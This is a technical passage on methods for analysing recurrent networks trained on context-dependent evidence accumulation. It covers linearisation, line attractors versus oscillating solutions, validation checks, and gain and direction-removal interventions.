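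Their results for a task based on rat recordings are harder to use. They report in one place that linear models performed at chance, and in another that linear models with three units often solved the task perfectly. The second statement can't be right for trials where the two sound cues conflict, because the correct answer on those trials is the XOR of rule and stimulus.

For an existing network, the analyst can use the record of active regions to check whether a context regularly involves two regions, each covering many inputs. If it does, the analyst can fit a separate linear map to each region and describe what causes the change between them.

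### Evidence accumulation without a line attractor

A network can also solve the two-stream task without the structure that the selection-vector analysis assumes. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan trained a reference network in the usual way. They then trained a second network on the same task and penalised it whenever a linear map could predict the reference network's activity from the second network's activity. The penalty ignored the part of the activity that produces the output, since both networks had to give the same answers. They also trained a third network, which had to differ from the first two.

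All 40 networks trained without the penalty formed the usual lines of fixed or slow points, but activity in the second network oscillated. Its fixed points were unstable, the linearised dynamics around them had no nearly neutral direction, and the network didn't directly use them to remember the total. Trajectories from different contexts differed in shape rather than in the region of state space they occupied, and a linear decoder identified the context much less reliably than it did in ordinary networks.

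A standard analysis of such a network could still find fixed points, take the leading left eigenvector s of the Jacobian at each, and compute s·i. But if the leading eigenvalues are 0.02 ± 0.5i in continuous time, the linear system rotates a displacement by half a radian per unit of time as the displacement slowly grows. After about 6.3 units of time, the displacement points the opposite way, so the sign of the pulse's "lasting effect" depends on when the analyst measures it. The split into input modulation and selection vector modulation would also be meaningless, because it divides up a final displacement that doesn't exist.

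A linear system with fixed coefficients can hold an arbitrary total at its output indefinitely only if it has a neutral direction. If the real network holds a total but the linearised one has no such direction, the operating point must be the wrong one for explaining the memory. Linearising around the oscillating trajectory p(t) instead of s may still work, because the direction that stores the evidence can then rotate with the activity.

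Ordinary networks generally did better than the oscillating ones under the training conditions, but the third network did moderately better when the evidence was very noisy, and it also coped with longer trials. Qian and Pehlevan note, however, that the ordinary networks' stable linear coding of the evidence matches recordings from animals better. Because oscillating networks can also do the task, success on it doesn't establish that a network has a line attractor. An analyst has to establish that separately before using s·i.

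### Checks on a linear description

The most direct check of the approximation is to run each context's linear network through whole trials not used to build it, with evidence of normal strength and no corrections along the way. As frozen-gate maps show, a map can match the network exactly on the input that produced it, so that match is not a test. The error should be measured as a fraction of the change that the evidence causes, because a large constant activity can make any error look small. Testing positive and negative pulses separately also helps, as does comparing the response to two pulses with the sum of the responses to each. In the two-unit accumulator, pulses of 0.1 would pass these tests and pulses of 1 would fail.

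A useful baseline is a linear network with the same gains in both contexts. If it predicts the trials almost as well as the gain-modulated network, the changes in gain explain little. Trials on which the two streams conflict are the most informative.

The analyst should then repeat the linearisation at many operating points. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo began their search for approximate fixed points from 10,000 states that their networks visited during the task. At each point found, the analyst can compute the gains, the leading eigenvalues and the effect of a pulse, using the same coordinates for every point. The analyst can also repeat the search with a stricter speed threshold. One linear network per context is a fair summary only if these quantities vary much less within a context than between contexts. If a network has a line attractor, its leading eigenvalue should be real and close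 to neutral, the other modes should decay clearly faster, and the state should stay near the line when the evidence stops.

Good predictions can still come from the wrong mechanism, as the equally good fits to the monkey recordings showed, so the last check is to intervene in the original network. To change one unit's gain without moving the operating point, an analyst can replace its curve g(x) with

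g(x + k) − g(x̂₀ + k) + g(x̂₀)

where x̂₀ is the unit's activation at the operating point. At x̂₀ the new curve gives the same activity as before, but its slope is g′(x̂₀ + k). In context A of the two-unit accumulator, setting k to 0.88 for the first unit and −0.88 for the second exchanges their gains. Small pulses should then accumulate with the sign of context B, even though the cue is still that of context A. If they don't, the gains at that point don't explain the switch.

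Interventions can also target directions in activity space. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* compares removing directions with removing individual units in networks trained on 11 tasks. Its score is high when removing one part of the activity impairs one task but spares another, and removing a second part does the reverse. For two unrelated tasks in a tanh network, removing individual units gave a score of 0.00. Removing groups of directions gave 0.37 when the directions had to be at right angles and 0.47 when they didn't. An analyst who silences only single units could therefore miss a function spread over many units. However, removing directions can push the network into states it never normally reaches. The control is to remove random directions that carry the same amount of activity and check that the network still performs both tasks.
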